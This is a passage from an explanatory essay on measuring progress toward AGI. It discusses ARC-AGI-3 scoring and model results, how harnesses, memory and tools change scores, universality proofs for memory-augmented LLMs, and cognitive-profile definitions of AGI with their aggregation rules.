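Suppose the baseline is 12 actions and the model takes 20. Its score is (12/20)² = 0.36, or 36%. It would have scored 100% with 12 actions and 25% with 24. The test software stops a model that reaches five times the baseline, which is 60 actions here, so the lowest possible score for a completed level is (1/5)², or 4%.

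Each level's score is weighted by the level's number, so later levels count more. In a game with six levels, the weights 1 to 6 add up to 21. If the example above was level 4, its score of 36% adds 4/21 × 36%, or about 6.9 percentage points, to the score for the game. A perfect score on that level would have added about 19 points. A model that never finishes the last level can score at most 15/21, or about 71%, on the game. The final score is the average of the scores for all the games.

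The limit of 1.15 stops one lucky shortcut from making up for a lot of bad play. (As printed, the formula squares the limit and allows 132% on a level. The technical report's text and ARC Prize's scoring guide both put the maximum at 115%.)

At first the baseline was the second-best player's count. ARC Prize switched to the median in April 2026, after finding that an unlucky early choice in one game could make that count impossible to match.

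The scoring annoyed some readers, including the forum user momom2, who in *momom2's shortform* called the contrast between "100% human-solvable" and under 1% for AI "basically p-hacking", meaning that ARC Prize had picked the measure that gave the most striking result. The squaring and the extra weight on late levels lower the score of anything less efficient than the baseline, but they can't explain scores below 1%. A model that finished every level would score 25% if it took twice as many actions as the baseline, and 6% if it took four times as many. To score 0.5%, a model has to leave nearly every level unfinished.

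### From under 1% to 100% in eight months

The leading models did that in March 2026. The table shows their scores on the semi-private games with two harnesses. ARC Prize's standard harness lets a model keep only the notes it writes. The model maker's own harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves.

| Model | Tested in 2026 | Standard harness | Maker's harness |
|---|---|---|---|
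| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | March | 0.4% | – |
| GPT-5.4 | March | 0.2% | – |
| Grok 4.20 | March | 0.1% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November–December | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | By December | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | By December | 81.2% | – |

The March figures use the revised baseline. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gives the original figures, which ranged from 0.00% to 0.37%. Two newer models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, also scored below 1%, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*.

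GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, a result that The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* called scandalous. The score puzzled OpenAI. The same model had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding open problem in mathematics. OpenAI reported in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that its own harness roughly tripled the score. In the public game cd82, no leading model had got past the first level with the standard harness, but Sol finished all six levels with OpenAI's. A model can evidently score low on ARC-AGI-3 and still have great ability elsewhere, and some of Sol's failure came from the test conditions.

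GPT-6 Astra's results followed in September. Many reports compared its 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, but Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that the two scores came from different harnesses. On the same harness as Sol, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still an eightfold rise in about two months.

ARC Prize runs each test only once, so small differences in score mean little. With the standard harness, Astra scored 35.2% with reasoning effort set to "none" but only 17.5% with it set to "low", for no obvious reason. Its scores with OpenAI's harness are much steadier, ranging from 96.7% to 99.9% across six effort levels (ARC Prize, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*).

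The latest scores are in Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026). TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) had already reported in November that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3. Claude Fable 5.2 leads on the standard harness.

Much smaller systems have improved too. The company Tufa Labs won the 2026 competition's ARC-AGI-3 track with 72.56%, although nobody claimed the $700,000 grand prize. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard. The entry ran a compressed version of a downloadable Chinese model on one graphics card for nine hours. Its agent tested hypotheses about a game in short bursts of moves and kept files of the rules it had confirmed or ruled out.

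### Fewer moves than people

Before the launch, ARC Prize expected people to remain more efficient in their actions than AI, which might finish the games but would need far more exploration. Astra proved this wrong. In a run at maximum effort with OpenAI's harness, it scored 98.6% and used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

ARC Prize found that models tended to play about as efficiently as people if they had figured out how a game worked, and to fail if they hadn't. Astra was unusually good at recording what it had figured out. It invented a compact notation for each game to track objects, rules and plans. For example, the note "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west" gives the player's position, what it was carrying and which way it was facing.

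This is a real achievement by Chollet's standard, since few actions means little experience. But the comparison slightly favors Astra. The people had no notepad, and ARC Prize asked them to wrap up after 20 minutes. It also paid them for finishing games but not for saving moves, so it made sense to press a few keys just to see what happened. Astra had unlimited time to think before each move. With paper, more time and a reason to be careful, people would probably have needed fewer actions too.

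Astra was also expensive. That run cost $17,332 for 55 games, or about $315 per game, while ARC Prize paid people about $13 per game they attempted, before bonuses. The cost matters to anyone who wants to use such a system, but Chollet's formula doesn't include money or computation.

The formula includes a term for priors, but the action count leaves it out. ARC Prize hoped to make priors equal by basing the games only on core knowledge. However, a model may have read about thousands of video games, and its developer may have trained it on many more in the style of ARC-AGI-3. Such a model would learn the test games quickly but might still be slow to learn anything else. People also have experience with video games, but not with the millions that a model could be trained on.

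To reduce this risk, ARC Prize made the hidden games different from the public ones and bars the labs from retaining test data. It also compares scores on the public and semi-private games for signs of a leak. That comparison is hard for outsiders to interpret because ARC Prize has given conflicting accounts of which games are harder. In its April report, it described the hidden games as much harder than the public ones, but in its current testing policy it describes the public games as harder than the semi-private ones. Since OpenAI keeps its training data secret, outsiders can't tell how much of Astra's speed came from practice on similar games.

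### Do the puzzles measure anything general?

In early 2025, Ben Recht, a computer scientist at Berkeley, criticized the first grid puzzles in Science News: "There's nothing about ARC that's general. It's so specific and weird." José Hernández-Orallo of the Universitat Politècnica de València suspected that they might only test image recognition, since earlier models did well when someone described the grids in words. Other critics pointed out that a system with enough computing power could generate masses of candidate answers and choose the best fit.

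Results from some very small programs support Recht's view. Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, describes a network he trained from scratch in an hour and a half on one graphics card, using only ARC puzzles. It scored 44% on the public ARC-AGI-1 evaluation set, higher than many LLMs. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, got 13.33% on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles with a program that has no neural network and uses 30 seconds of processor time per puzzle. The released version of o3 scored only about 3% on that test in April 2025.

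Vakde's network can't write a sentence, so a decent score on grid puzzles doesn't require general intelligence. Chollet could reply that learning a lot from little data is what he wanted to reward. But his formula averages over a range of tasks, and a test of one kind of puzzle covers a very narrow range. A good score shows efficient learning within that range, but not whether it extends any further.

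The older objections apply less to ARC-AGI-3. Trying everything uses up actions, which sharply lowers the squared score. A model can still search through thousands of possible moves in its own working without lowering its score, but the search is useless unless the model has first worked out the rules correctly. The games also vary much more than the grid puzzles do. And unlike Vakde's network, Astra can also write essays and programs, so its result adds evidence about learning to the evidence about breadth from other tests.

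The ARC-AGI tests have also detected some real changes in models. ARC-AGI-1 separated reasoning models from ordinary LLMs when many other benchmarks no longer showed clear differences between models. ARC Prize credits ARC-AGI-2 with tracking the improvements that made coding agents useful in 2025, although scores on many other tests rose in the same months.

ARC Prize does not treat a perfect score as proof of AGI. It said so at the launch, and after Astra's result it wrote that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". It describes the games as closed and deterministic: the same action in the same situation always has the same effect, and every level has a definite end. By contrast, a new manager who cuts prices can't replay the month to see what would have happened otherwise, and her job has no definite point at which she has succeeded. The games also last only minutes, so a perfect score would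 not show that a model had overcome the limitation Bubeck saw in GPT-4, which could not retain what a user had taught it the day before.

The test is more useful for ruling out AGI than for confirming it. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Since untrained people can learn these games, a system that can't learn them does not meet the definition. ARC Prize also believes a future AGI should be able to solve them with the standard harness, and no model has done so yet.

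But ordinary people would not score 100% either. Using ARC Prize's charts, momom2 estimated that the average person would score between 40% and 80%. That is a rough guess made with an AI's help, but it is consistent with people finishing a public game in 42% of attempts. Claude Fable 5.2's 81.2% may already meet the standard of one typical adult. Only the scores from the makers' own harnesses come close to the combined ability of everyone who finished a level, and those count only if the harness is part of the system being judged.

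## Whether a model's tools, memory and software count

GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the semi-private ARC-AGI-3 games with ARC Prize's standard harness and 99.9% with OpenAI's memory features switched on. Anyone who wants a single score has to decide whether the software around the model counts as part of it. The same question comes up whenever an LLM searches the web or runs a program. Some researchers think tools obviously count, because tools are how an LLM could become generally intelligent.

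### Why language might be enough

Agüera y Arcas, who considers even the first LLMs general, called language an "AGI-complete" task in his interview with Musser, because mastering it makes so many other tasks possible. People can put almost any intellectual task into words, so they can at least give it to a model that handles language. Where the model is weak, it can use other software. For example, it can write a search query for this morning's exchange rate, which isn't in its training data, and save its work to a file so that it can read the next day what it would otherwise not retain. In their 2023 essay, Agüera y Arcas and Norvig already listed "calling out to other services to take actions" among the things LLMs could do.

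Musser points out that human minds don't depend on language in this way, since people who lose their language through brain damage can still do maths and play chess. Agüera y Arcas replies that LLMs are different because their linguistic and reasoning abilities are not cleanly separated.

Seth Herd, who had spent about 20 years studying how the brain controls its own thinking, made a more detailed version of the argument on the forum LessWrong in 2023. In *Capabilities and alignment of LLM cognitive architectures*, he compared an LLM to a person with excellent automatic language processing but no goals, no memory of past events and no ability to stop and think. He thought ordinary software could supply much of what was missing:

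- **Executive function.** A script asks the model to split a goal into smaller ones, then asks whether each attempt worked and what to try next.
- **Episodic memory.** The software saves what happened as text, searches for similar episodes later and pastes them into the model's input.
- **Senses and actions.** Other programs recognize images, transcribe speech or operate websites.

Herd expected these parts to help each other. For example, if a system failed to order a hairbrush online, it could work out which step went wrong and look up how it had handled that step on a similar site. He borrowed the name "cognitive architecture" from psychology, where it means a computer model of how the mind's parts work together.

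He acknowledged that the early systems were poor. AutoGPT, a program that called GPT-4 repeatedly to pursue a goal, often got stuck in loops and had accomplished little of real use. He also thought larger models might overtake the approach. Developers have since trained some of his "executive function" into the models, so a reasoning model can check a step and abandon it without relying on a script.

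### How a tool call works

Suppose someone asks a model for 48,367 × 91,254. In 2023 Marcus and Davis complained that LLMs could not reliably multiply five-digit numbers. A model with a calculator gets the answer like this:

1. The harness gives the model the question, along with a description of the calculator and the format for using it.
2. The model predicts the next words as usual. Its training makes a tool call likely here, so it writes something like `multiply(48367, 91254)`.
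3. The harness recognizes the format, pauses the model and passes the two numbers to an ordinary program.
4. The program returns 4,413,682,218, and the harness adds this to the text.
5. The model continues from the longer text, which now contains the answer, and writes a reply to the user.

The model has to recognize that the question calls for multiplication, copy ten digits correctly and use the result sensibly, but it doesn't do the multiplication itself. These steps are fairly easy here. They become harder when a user asks, for example, whether a hospital can afford a new scanner, because the model then has to work out what to calculate.

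The steps are the same for a web search, except that the result is a page of text. For memory, the model writes a note to a file and requests it later. The argument from tools therefore depends heavily on the model's judgment about when to use them. If a model is overconfident about a fact, it may never look it up.

### From choosing tools to writing them

*ReAct* (2022) describes an early version of this loop, in which a model alternated between reasoning in words and taking actions such as looking something up on Wikipedia. *Toolformer* (Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues, 2023) describes a model trained to choose when to call a calculator, a search engine, a calendar or a translation system. The training needed only a handful of demonstrations per tool, and the model often did about as well as much larger ones. *HuggingGPT* (Shen, Song and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that used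 ChatGPT to coordinate other AI models from Hugging Face, a site where developers share them. ChatGPT split a request into steps, picked a model for each step from its description, and summarized the results. Shen and colleagues presented this as a way towards AGI.

Some early gains depended heavily on the people who wrote the prompts. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) found that ReAct's success on planning tasks came mainly from worked examples in the prompt that closely resembled the test tasks. Even replacing words with synonyms could reduce that success.

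Tools also did little for a model that used them badly. *GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) contains 466 questions that are simple but tedious for a person with a web browser. One question is how many patients enrolled in a particular acne trial, according to a US government website. People answered 92% of the questions correctly, while GPT-4 with plugins answered 15%. Mialon and colleagues suggested that a system that solved the whole set would arguably count as Competent AGI on the Levels of AGI scale. The best entry listed in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) scored 64.8% on the 165 public questions.

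Current coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex give the model a file system and a command line, so it can write and run a program when no existing tool fits. This strengthens Agüera y Arcas's case, because nobody has to foresee which tools the model will need.

*PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much tools add to a model's score. Its harness records every board and move of an ARC-AGI-3 game in a log, which can exceed 300,000 lines. On the public games, GPT-5.5 scored 23.1% when it could only read files, 27.2% when it could also search them for patterns, and 38.3% when it could write Python programs to analyse them. Adding tools for writing and editing files raised the score to 41.2%.

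The log also partly answers Bubeck's complaint that GPT-4 remembered nothing between sessions. Fox and colleagues had GPT-5.6 play the dungeon game NetHack five times in a row. Its best score over the five games averaged 24.5% when it kept the log from one game to the next, compared with 13.5% for an agent without a log. But all five games used the same random seed, so the result shows that the model could use its records of familiar circumstances, and is weaker evidence that it had become better at NetHack in general.

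### A universal computer that isn't intelligent

The argument also has a mathematical version. Schuurmans (2023) proved in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* that an LLM with an external memory can simulate any computer program.

An LLM alone can read only a limited amount of text at a time, which restricts the programs it can run. Schuurmans, a computer scientist at Google and the University of Alberta, removed this limit by connecting Google's model Flan-U-PaLM to a memory that could grow indefinitely. He had the combined system imitate a universal Turing machine, a simple imaginary computer that can run any program written on its tape.

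The machine Schuurmans chose has 15 internal states and a tape of 0s and 1s. At each step it reads one symbol and looks up in a table what to write, which way to move and which state comes next. In state A, for example, it leaves the symbol unchanged and moves right, then switches to state B if the symbol was a 0 or stays in A if it was a 1. He turned each state into a prompt. Ordinary software inserted the current symbol, the model replied with the instructions for that step, and the software carried them out.

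Fifteen states and two symbols make 30 combinations, but one state does the same thing whichever symbol it reads, so there are 29 different cases. Schuurmans tried all of them, and the model got every one right. These 29 checks were enough for a proof because every step of every possible program is one of these cases, and he had set the model to always give the same reply to the same prompt.

The role of the outside software was a weak point, as Schuurmans later acknowledged. In *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024) replaced that software with a single prompt that made Gemini 1.5 Pro apply 2,027 rules correctly. The model read a growing text through a small moving window and added its output to the end. Something outside the model still has to store the text outside the window.

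Neither result is much evidence of intelligence. A cheap laptop is also universal, apart from its finite memory, and so was ENIAC, the computer that Agüera y Arcas and Norvig compared the LLMs of 2023 to. A universal machine can run a program for diagnosing illness or proving theorems, but somebody has to supply the program, and most of the intelligence goes into writing it. In Schuurmans's experiment, the model only had to look up the right line in a table. He could not get it to follow instructions of the form "if this, do that, otherwise do something else" reliably, and had to rewrite his prompts to avoid them.

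The proof rebuts one objection, that an LLM's limited input rules out general intelligence in principle. But only experiments can show whether a particular model can work out what to do with its memory.

### What the two harnesses keep

The Astra results on ARC-AGI-3 are the best evidence so far of how much the surrounding software can matter. With the same model and the same games, the score depended heavily on what information the harness kept.

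ARC Prize uses the same standard harness for every company's model. The harness keeps the boards and the model's visible replies, and prompts the model to include in those replies any information it may need later. It discards the hidden reasoning behind each move and, when the history gets too long, drops the oldest turns.

The other harness, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, uses memory features designed by the model's maker. For Astra, it passes the hidden reasoning from one request to the next and summarizes old turns (called compaction) instead of dropping them. The adapter gives Astra no information about the games.

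The table gives the results on the 55 semi-private games at each level of reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model thinks before it answers. Costs are rounded to the nearest thousand dollars.

| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Adapter score | Standard cost | Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
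| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

Astra did better at its lowest effort with the adapter than at its highest effort with the standard harness, and the run cost less. On games solved with both harnesses, ARC Prize found that the adapter used 49% fewer tokens. Runs at higher effort also tended to cost less, probably because a model that understands a game needs fewer moves to finish it.

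In the bottom row, marked "none", Astra still scored 61.5 points higher with the adapter. If "none" means that Astra did no hidden reasoning, the adapter had no reasoning to pass on, so most of the gain would have to come from how the adapter handles old turns or from some difference in format. But ARC Prize ran each test only once, and nobody has separated these causes for Astra.

### Why forgetting costs so much

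In *When the harness decides success* (2026), Lencevicius, who works at Microsoft, separated the effect of the model from that of its harness, the software that runs it. In the first task, which was artificial, a model learned a fact early on and needed it much later to choose between ten options. OpenAI's small model GPT-6 Luna answered correctly in all 200 trials when it could see the full history. It also got all 200 right when the harness dropped old turns but let it look the fact up. When the harness dropped old turns and the model couldn't look the fact up, it got 15 right, slightly fewer than the 20 expected from guessing. A small Claude model showed the same pattern.

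This suggests why ARC-AGI-3 is so hard for a model that loses its history. A player works out from a few experiments that a certain switch reverses the guards, and can't look this rule up later. Once the harness drops those turns, a model that made no note of the rule has to rediscover it, and every extra move lowers its score. In Lencevicius's close copy of the standard harness, the history can hold 175,000 characters. Each board has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, only about 40 boards would fit.

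He then ran Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash on four public games, changing one part of the harness at a time.

| Old turns | Invited to take notes | Hidden reasoning kept | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped (standard) | Yes | No | 9% |
| Summarized | Yes | No | 63% |
| Summarized | No | No | 36% |
| Summarized (adapter) | No | Yes | 72% |

Summarizing old turns instead of dropping them closed 86% of the gap between the two harnesses and raised the score in all four games. Keeping the hidden reasoning also seems to help, but Lencevicius warns that the size of that effect is very uncertain. Each average comes from one counted run per game, and two runs of the same game with the same setup scored 58% and 18%. Replacing one disputed run would raise the 36% to 50%. He also chose games where the adapter was known to help a lot.

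Dropping turns can also raise costs. In the artificial task, it used fewer tokens but cost about three to four times as much. AI companies give a large discount on text that a model has already processed, and cutting the start of the history loses much of that discount.

The adapter score seems fairer for comparing Astra with people. The people who played these games had no notepad, but they kept their train of thought from one move to the next and could remember the start of the game. ARC Prize has good reason to keep the standard harness, because it puts every company's model under the same conditions. It is reasonable to expect a future AGI to manage with visible notes alone, but the human players were not tested that way.

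### When Astra could write programs

ARC Prize also ran Astra in Fox and colleagues' harness, where it could run its own code in a sandbox, a sealed-off computer. Astra built a set of tools for each game. In the maze game tu93, it started with a route-finding program, maze_solver.py. It added combat_solver.py when it met enemies and patrol_solver.py when some of them moved. A fourth program compared its predictions with what happened on the board. For longer games, Astra wrote small libraries of code.

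Astra wrote its patrol-solving programs without being told to, so they are good evidence that it can analyse an unfamiliar problem. But a computer running those programs can search thousands of routes without a mistake, which no human player could do. ARC Prize therefore treats these results as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

### Who gets the credit

People depend on tools too. An accountant is slow without a spreadsheet, and much of modern mathematics would be impossible without paper. Employers let accountants use spreadsheets because they care about the finished accounts. If AGI is defined by paid work, as it is in OpenAI's charter, a model should likewise be judged with whatever tools it would have on the job.

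Under a definition based on cognitive ability, a model and the people it is compared with should have the same tools. If the model has a code interpreter, the people should have one too, along with enough skill to use it, or neither should have one. Comparing a model that can write programs with people who have no pen and paper doesn't show which has more cognitive ability at the task.

The harder problem is that a harness can contain its builder's ideas. ARC Prize's program that replays recorded human games is an extreme case, since all the intelligence in it is human. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) points out that a harness can show the model an ARC-AGI-3 board as an image, a grid of symbols, a list of objects or a list of what just changed. The list of objects is a subtler case, because it saves the model from having to find them, which is part of the puzzle.

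*ARC-AGI-3* reports that ARC Prize tested how well such ideas carry over by hiring researchers to build harnesses around three of the public games, then trying the harnesses on the full public set. With one of them, the "Duke harness", Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a version of the game TR87 but stayed at 0% on BP35. ARC Prize concluded that success on games the designers have seen doesn't transfer to games they haven't. The example doesn't quite support this, because neither TR87 nor BP35 is among the three games the paper names, and the harness still helped greatly with one of them.

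Newer results suggest that strong models need less of the harness designer's insight. Fox and colleagues compared their harness, which has a prompt of about 30 lines, with a rival harness whose prompt of about 600 lines tells the model to write and update a simulator of each game. GPT-5.5 scored 41.2% with the short prompt and 45.1% with the long one, a difference close to the margin of error. With the short prompt, it sometimes wrote a simulator without being told to.

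The model matters a great deal even when the harness stays the same. In Fox and colleagues' harness, Anthropic's Fable 5 scored 82.1% counting the better of two attempts at each game, while GPT-5.5 scored only 60.1% counting the best of five. With a more elaborate harness, described in *Schema* (2026), Fable 5 finished all 25 public games in fewer actions than the human baseline. Because those games were public, this result is weaker evidence of general ability than Astra's results on hidden games.

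A sensible rule is to count whatever the system would also have on a task its designers had never seen. That includes memory, a web browser and a command line, but not a list of hints about grid games, however well the model uses it.

Judging "the model alone" would not avoid the problem, because what counts as part of the model keeps changing. ARC Prize expects the best general ideas from harnesses to end up inside commercial models, and gives step-by-step reasoning as an example. Outside researchers first used prompts to get GPT-3 to reason this way, and OpenAI later built the technique into o1. Companies may also run hidden tools when a model answers a customer's question, and outsiders cannot check whether they do.

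### What to report

Anyone who publishes a score should therefore describe the whole system that earned it:

- **The model**, with its exact version and reasoning effort. Astra's score with the standard harness ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% depending on effort.
- **The prompt**, including any worked examples or hints. A persona alone doubled GPT-4.5's win rate in the Turing Test.
- **The tools**, and whether the people in the human baseline had them too.
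- **The memory**, meaning what the harness keeps, summarizes or drops between steps.
- **The cost**, because a system can sometimes buy a higher score with more attempts or more computation.

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* already lists much of this for GAIA. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 58.2% at low effort with one harness, for $73, and 55.8% at high effort with another, for $185. The scores differ by only about four questions, but a buyer who saw only the scores wouldn't know that the second setup cost two and a half times as much.

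A complete claim about Astra would be that it scored 99.9% on 55 hidden games in a single run that cost $18,817, working at high effort with OpenAI's compaction and retained reasoning, but with no hints about the games and no code interpreter.

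## Scoring a model on a list of human cognitive abilities

Even a full account of how Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 would show only how well it learns small games, not whether it can follow a film or remember next week what a user said today. Psychologists have the same difficulty with people, so they measure many abilities separately, such as memory, reasoning and perception. The resulting set of scores is called a cognitive profile. Two groups of researchers have proposed making such profiles for AI systems.

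### A map of human abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that at least matches a well-educated adult in the range of its cognitive abilities and its skill at each. The paper's 33 authors include Gary Marcus, a critic of the "Sparks" paper.

The list of abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory. For over a century, psychologists have given people many different tests and looked at which scores rise and fall together. If scores on one vocabulary test track scores on another much more closely than they track reaction speed, then vocabulary and reaction speed are classed as separate abilities. Psychologists find these groups of related scores with a statistical method called factor analysis. CHC theory arranges the results in three levels, with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and visual processing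 in the middle, and over 80 narrow abilities at the bottom. Most major intelligence tests now follow this scheme.

*A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) lists 16 broad abilities in psychologist Kevin McGrew's version of the theory. McGrew is also one of Hendrycks's co-authors. Hendrycks and colleagues left out physical abilities, such as smell, touch and motor skills, because they wanted to measure the mind rather than sensors or limbs. They also split McGrew's heading for long-term memory into storage and retrieval, which affects the total more than one might expect.

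### How a model earns its points

Each of the ten domains is worth 10 points, and a total of 100 means AGI. The points in each domain are split among particular skills. General knowledge, for example, has two points each for common sense, science, social science, history and culture.

To earn the points for common sense, a model has to score above 85% on a benchmark about everyday physical situations and above 80% on one about everyday morality. It can't use a search engine, and there is no partial credit. Science is scored using Advanced Placement exams, which American students take at secondary school. A top mark in physics, chemistry or biology earns one point, and top marks in any two earn both available points. A third adds nothing, since the aim is to check for a decent knowledge of science, not mastery of every subject.

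Hendrycks and colleagues specify tasks instead of publishing a fixed set of questions, so anyone can grade a model using the best tests available at the time. This makes the definition less likely to become outdated than an ordinary benchmark, but two graders may give the same model different totals. A model with partial ability can also score zero if it falls below the pass mark. GPT-4 scored zero for planning, although it had solved 34% of the plain Blocksworld problems in the study by Valmeekam and colleagues.

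The human standard is higher than "well-educated adult" suggests. According to the paper, a score of 100 represents a highly proficient person who has mastered everything on the list, and a college degree isn't enough. Students who earn the top mark on an Advanced Placement exam are often in about the top fifth of those who took it. A history graduate who has forgotten calculus would lose two points and, on a strict reading, would not have general intelligence.

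### The scores of GPT-4 and GPT-5

| Domain (10 points each) | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Explain what a positive externality is | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a long document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a problem in geometry or calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip to three cities with few direct flights | 0 | 7 |
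| Working memory | Add a number to a short list, then reverse it | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall an address from earlier in the day | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses of a pencil | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the way through a drawn maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Say whether "tref" and "gref" rhyme | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy as much text as possible in 60 seconds | 3 | 3 |
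| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

GPT-4 scored zero on vision and hearing because the version in the table could not process images or sound. Its zero on long-term memory storage is more interesting because GPT-5 also scored zero. This domain covers an ability Bubeck found missing in GPT-4, keeping new information from recent experience. One task is to summarize the end of a novel draft that the user shared the day before.

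GPT-5 also got none of the four memory retrieval points given for avoiding hallucinations, or invented facts. One question is about the key strategy Napoleon used to win his South African campaign, though he never campaigned there.

These scores are now old. In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' website still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and no total seems to have been published for any 2026 model. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) lists results for GPT-6 Astra in areas such as science, software engineering, computer use and professional work, but notes that some proposed dimensions of general intelligence had not been tested directly.

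Astra would probably beat GPT-5's score of 57. Of the three reasoning points that GPT-5 missed, two were for induction and one was for working out unstated rules from feedback, and the ARC-AGI-3 games require both. The games don't test its hearing, though, or whether it remembers anything the next day. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote in October 2025 that a score of 100 was unlikely within a year. They were probably right, but that is hard to check without new scores.

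### Can a strong ability hide a missing one?

A chatbot can seem to remember a long project because the software puts all the earlier messages back into its input each time. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a "capability contortion", meaning that a strength (handling very long inputs) covers for a weakness (the lack of long-term memory). They object that it is expensive and breaks down when a task involves days or weeks of accumulated material. They say web search similarly hides a model's unreliable recall of what it learned in training. They suggest that real long-term memory might be a module that keeps adjusting the model's weights as it gains experience.

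A test meant to measure one ability can measure another instead. Suppose a tester checks a model's long-term storage by asking it to recall an address from an earlier conversation. If that conversation is still in the model's input, a correct answer shows only working memory, so the tester has to start a new session before asking.

It is less clear that notes in a file shouldn't count. Fox and colleagues' log helped GPT-5.6 improve at NetHack from one game to the next, and for other people's purposes, someone with a poor memory who keeps a good diary does remember appointments. Burnell and colleagues judge a system only by what it accomplishes, so they would accept the notes if the people in the comparison could keep notes too. Whether an AGI must also learn by changing the model itself is a separate dispute.

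### Google DeepMind's ten faculties

Burnell and colleagues published their own list in March 2026. It has eight basic faculties and two that combine them:

- **Perception** and **generation** cover taking in information and producing text, speech or actions.
- **Attention**, **learning**, **memory** and **metacognition** (thinking about one's own thinking) have separate places, and knowledge of facts comes under memory.
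- **Reasoning** means drawing valid conclusions. **Executive functions** include planning, resisting distractions and switching between approaches.
- **Problem solving** and **social cognition** draw on several of the others at once.

The list includes some abilities that few AI benchmarks test, such as discarding outdated information and remembering to do something at the right time, like buying milk when you reach the shop. It leaves out speed, which depends partly on a system's hardware and network connection, but Burnell and colleagues would still measure speed on every task.

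In their procedure, testers first give the system a wide range of tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be private, vary in format and difficulty, and pass an independent audit. Testers then give the same tasks to a large, representative sample of adults under the same conditions. Finally, they calculate what percentage of those people the system outperforms on each faculty. This resembles the Levels of AGI scale, except that each faculty gets its own percentile and there is no total score.

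Burnell and colleagues write that a system below the human median on even one faculty shows significant cognitive weaknesses. By that standard, nearly everyone has significant cognitive weaknesses. If the ten faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all of them (½ to the tenth power). People who are good at one thing tend to be good at others, so the share is larger, but a typical person would still fall below the median on several. A machine that beat the median on all ten would have more even abilities than most of the people it was compared with.

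So far this is mostly a plan. The paper's three profiles describe hypothetical systems, and tests for several of the abilities did not exist when it came out. To help fill the gaps, Google announced a contest on Kaggle, a data science competition site, inviting outsiders to design tests for five of the abilities.

### Three ways to add up a profile

Hendrycks and colleagues add up the ten scores, which amounts to averaging them. Someone who thinks an AGI can't have serious gaps might prefer a different rule.

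Suppose one system scores 90% on nine abilities and 10% on long-term memory, and a second scores 75% on all ten. The pass mark is 75%.

| Rule | Uneven system | Even system |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 82% (pass) | 75% (pass) |
| Geometric mean | 72% (fail) | 75% (pass) |
| Lowest ability | 10% (fail) | 75% (pass) |

The geometric mean is the tenth root of all ten scores multiplied together:

$$\left(90^9 \times 10\right)^{1/10} \approx 72$$

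The geometric mean is more sensitive than the average to a low score. If the uneven system's memory score fell from 10% to 5%, its average would drop by only half a point, to 81.5%, but its geometric mean would drop by almost five points, to about 67%. The uneven system ranks first by the average and second by the other two rules, although its abilities are the same in every row.

*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) applies this idea to the real scores. Fourati argues that general intelligence requires adequate ability in every domain, but a plain average lets a model make up for a missing ability with strengths elsewhere. He calculates a geometric mean of 16% for GPT-5, compared with an average of 58% (his total differs slightly from the 57% in the table above).

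The 16% is an artefact of how Fourati handled zeros. GPT-5 scored zero for memory storage, so its true geometric mean is zero, because a geometric mean multiplies the scores together. Fourati avoided this by replacing zeros with a tiny positive number, and his result matches a replacement of one-millionth of full marks. A replacement of 1% of full marks would have given about 39%. Nobody can measure memory finely enough to choose between those two replacements.

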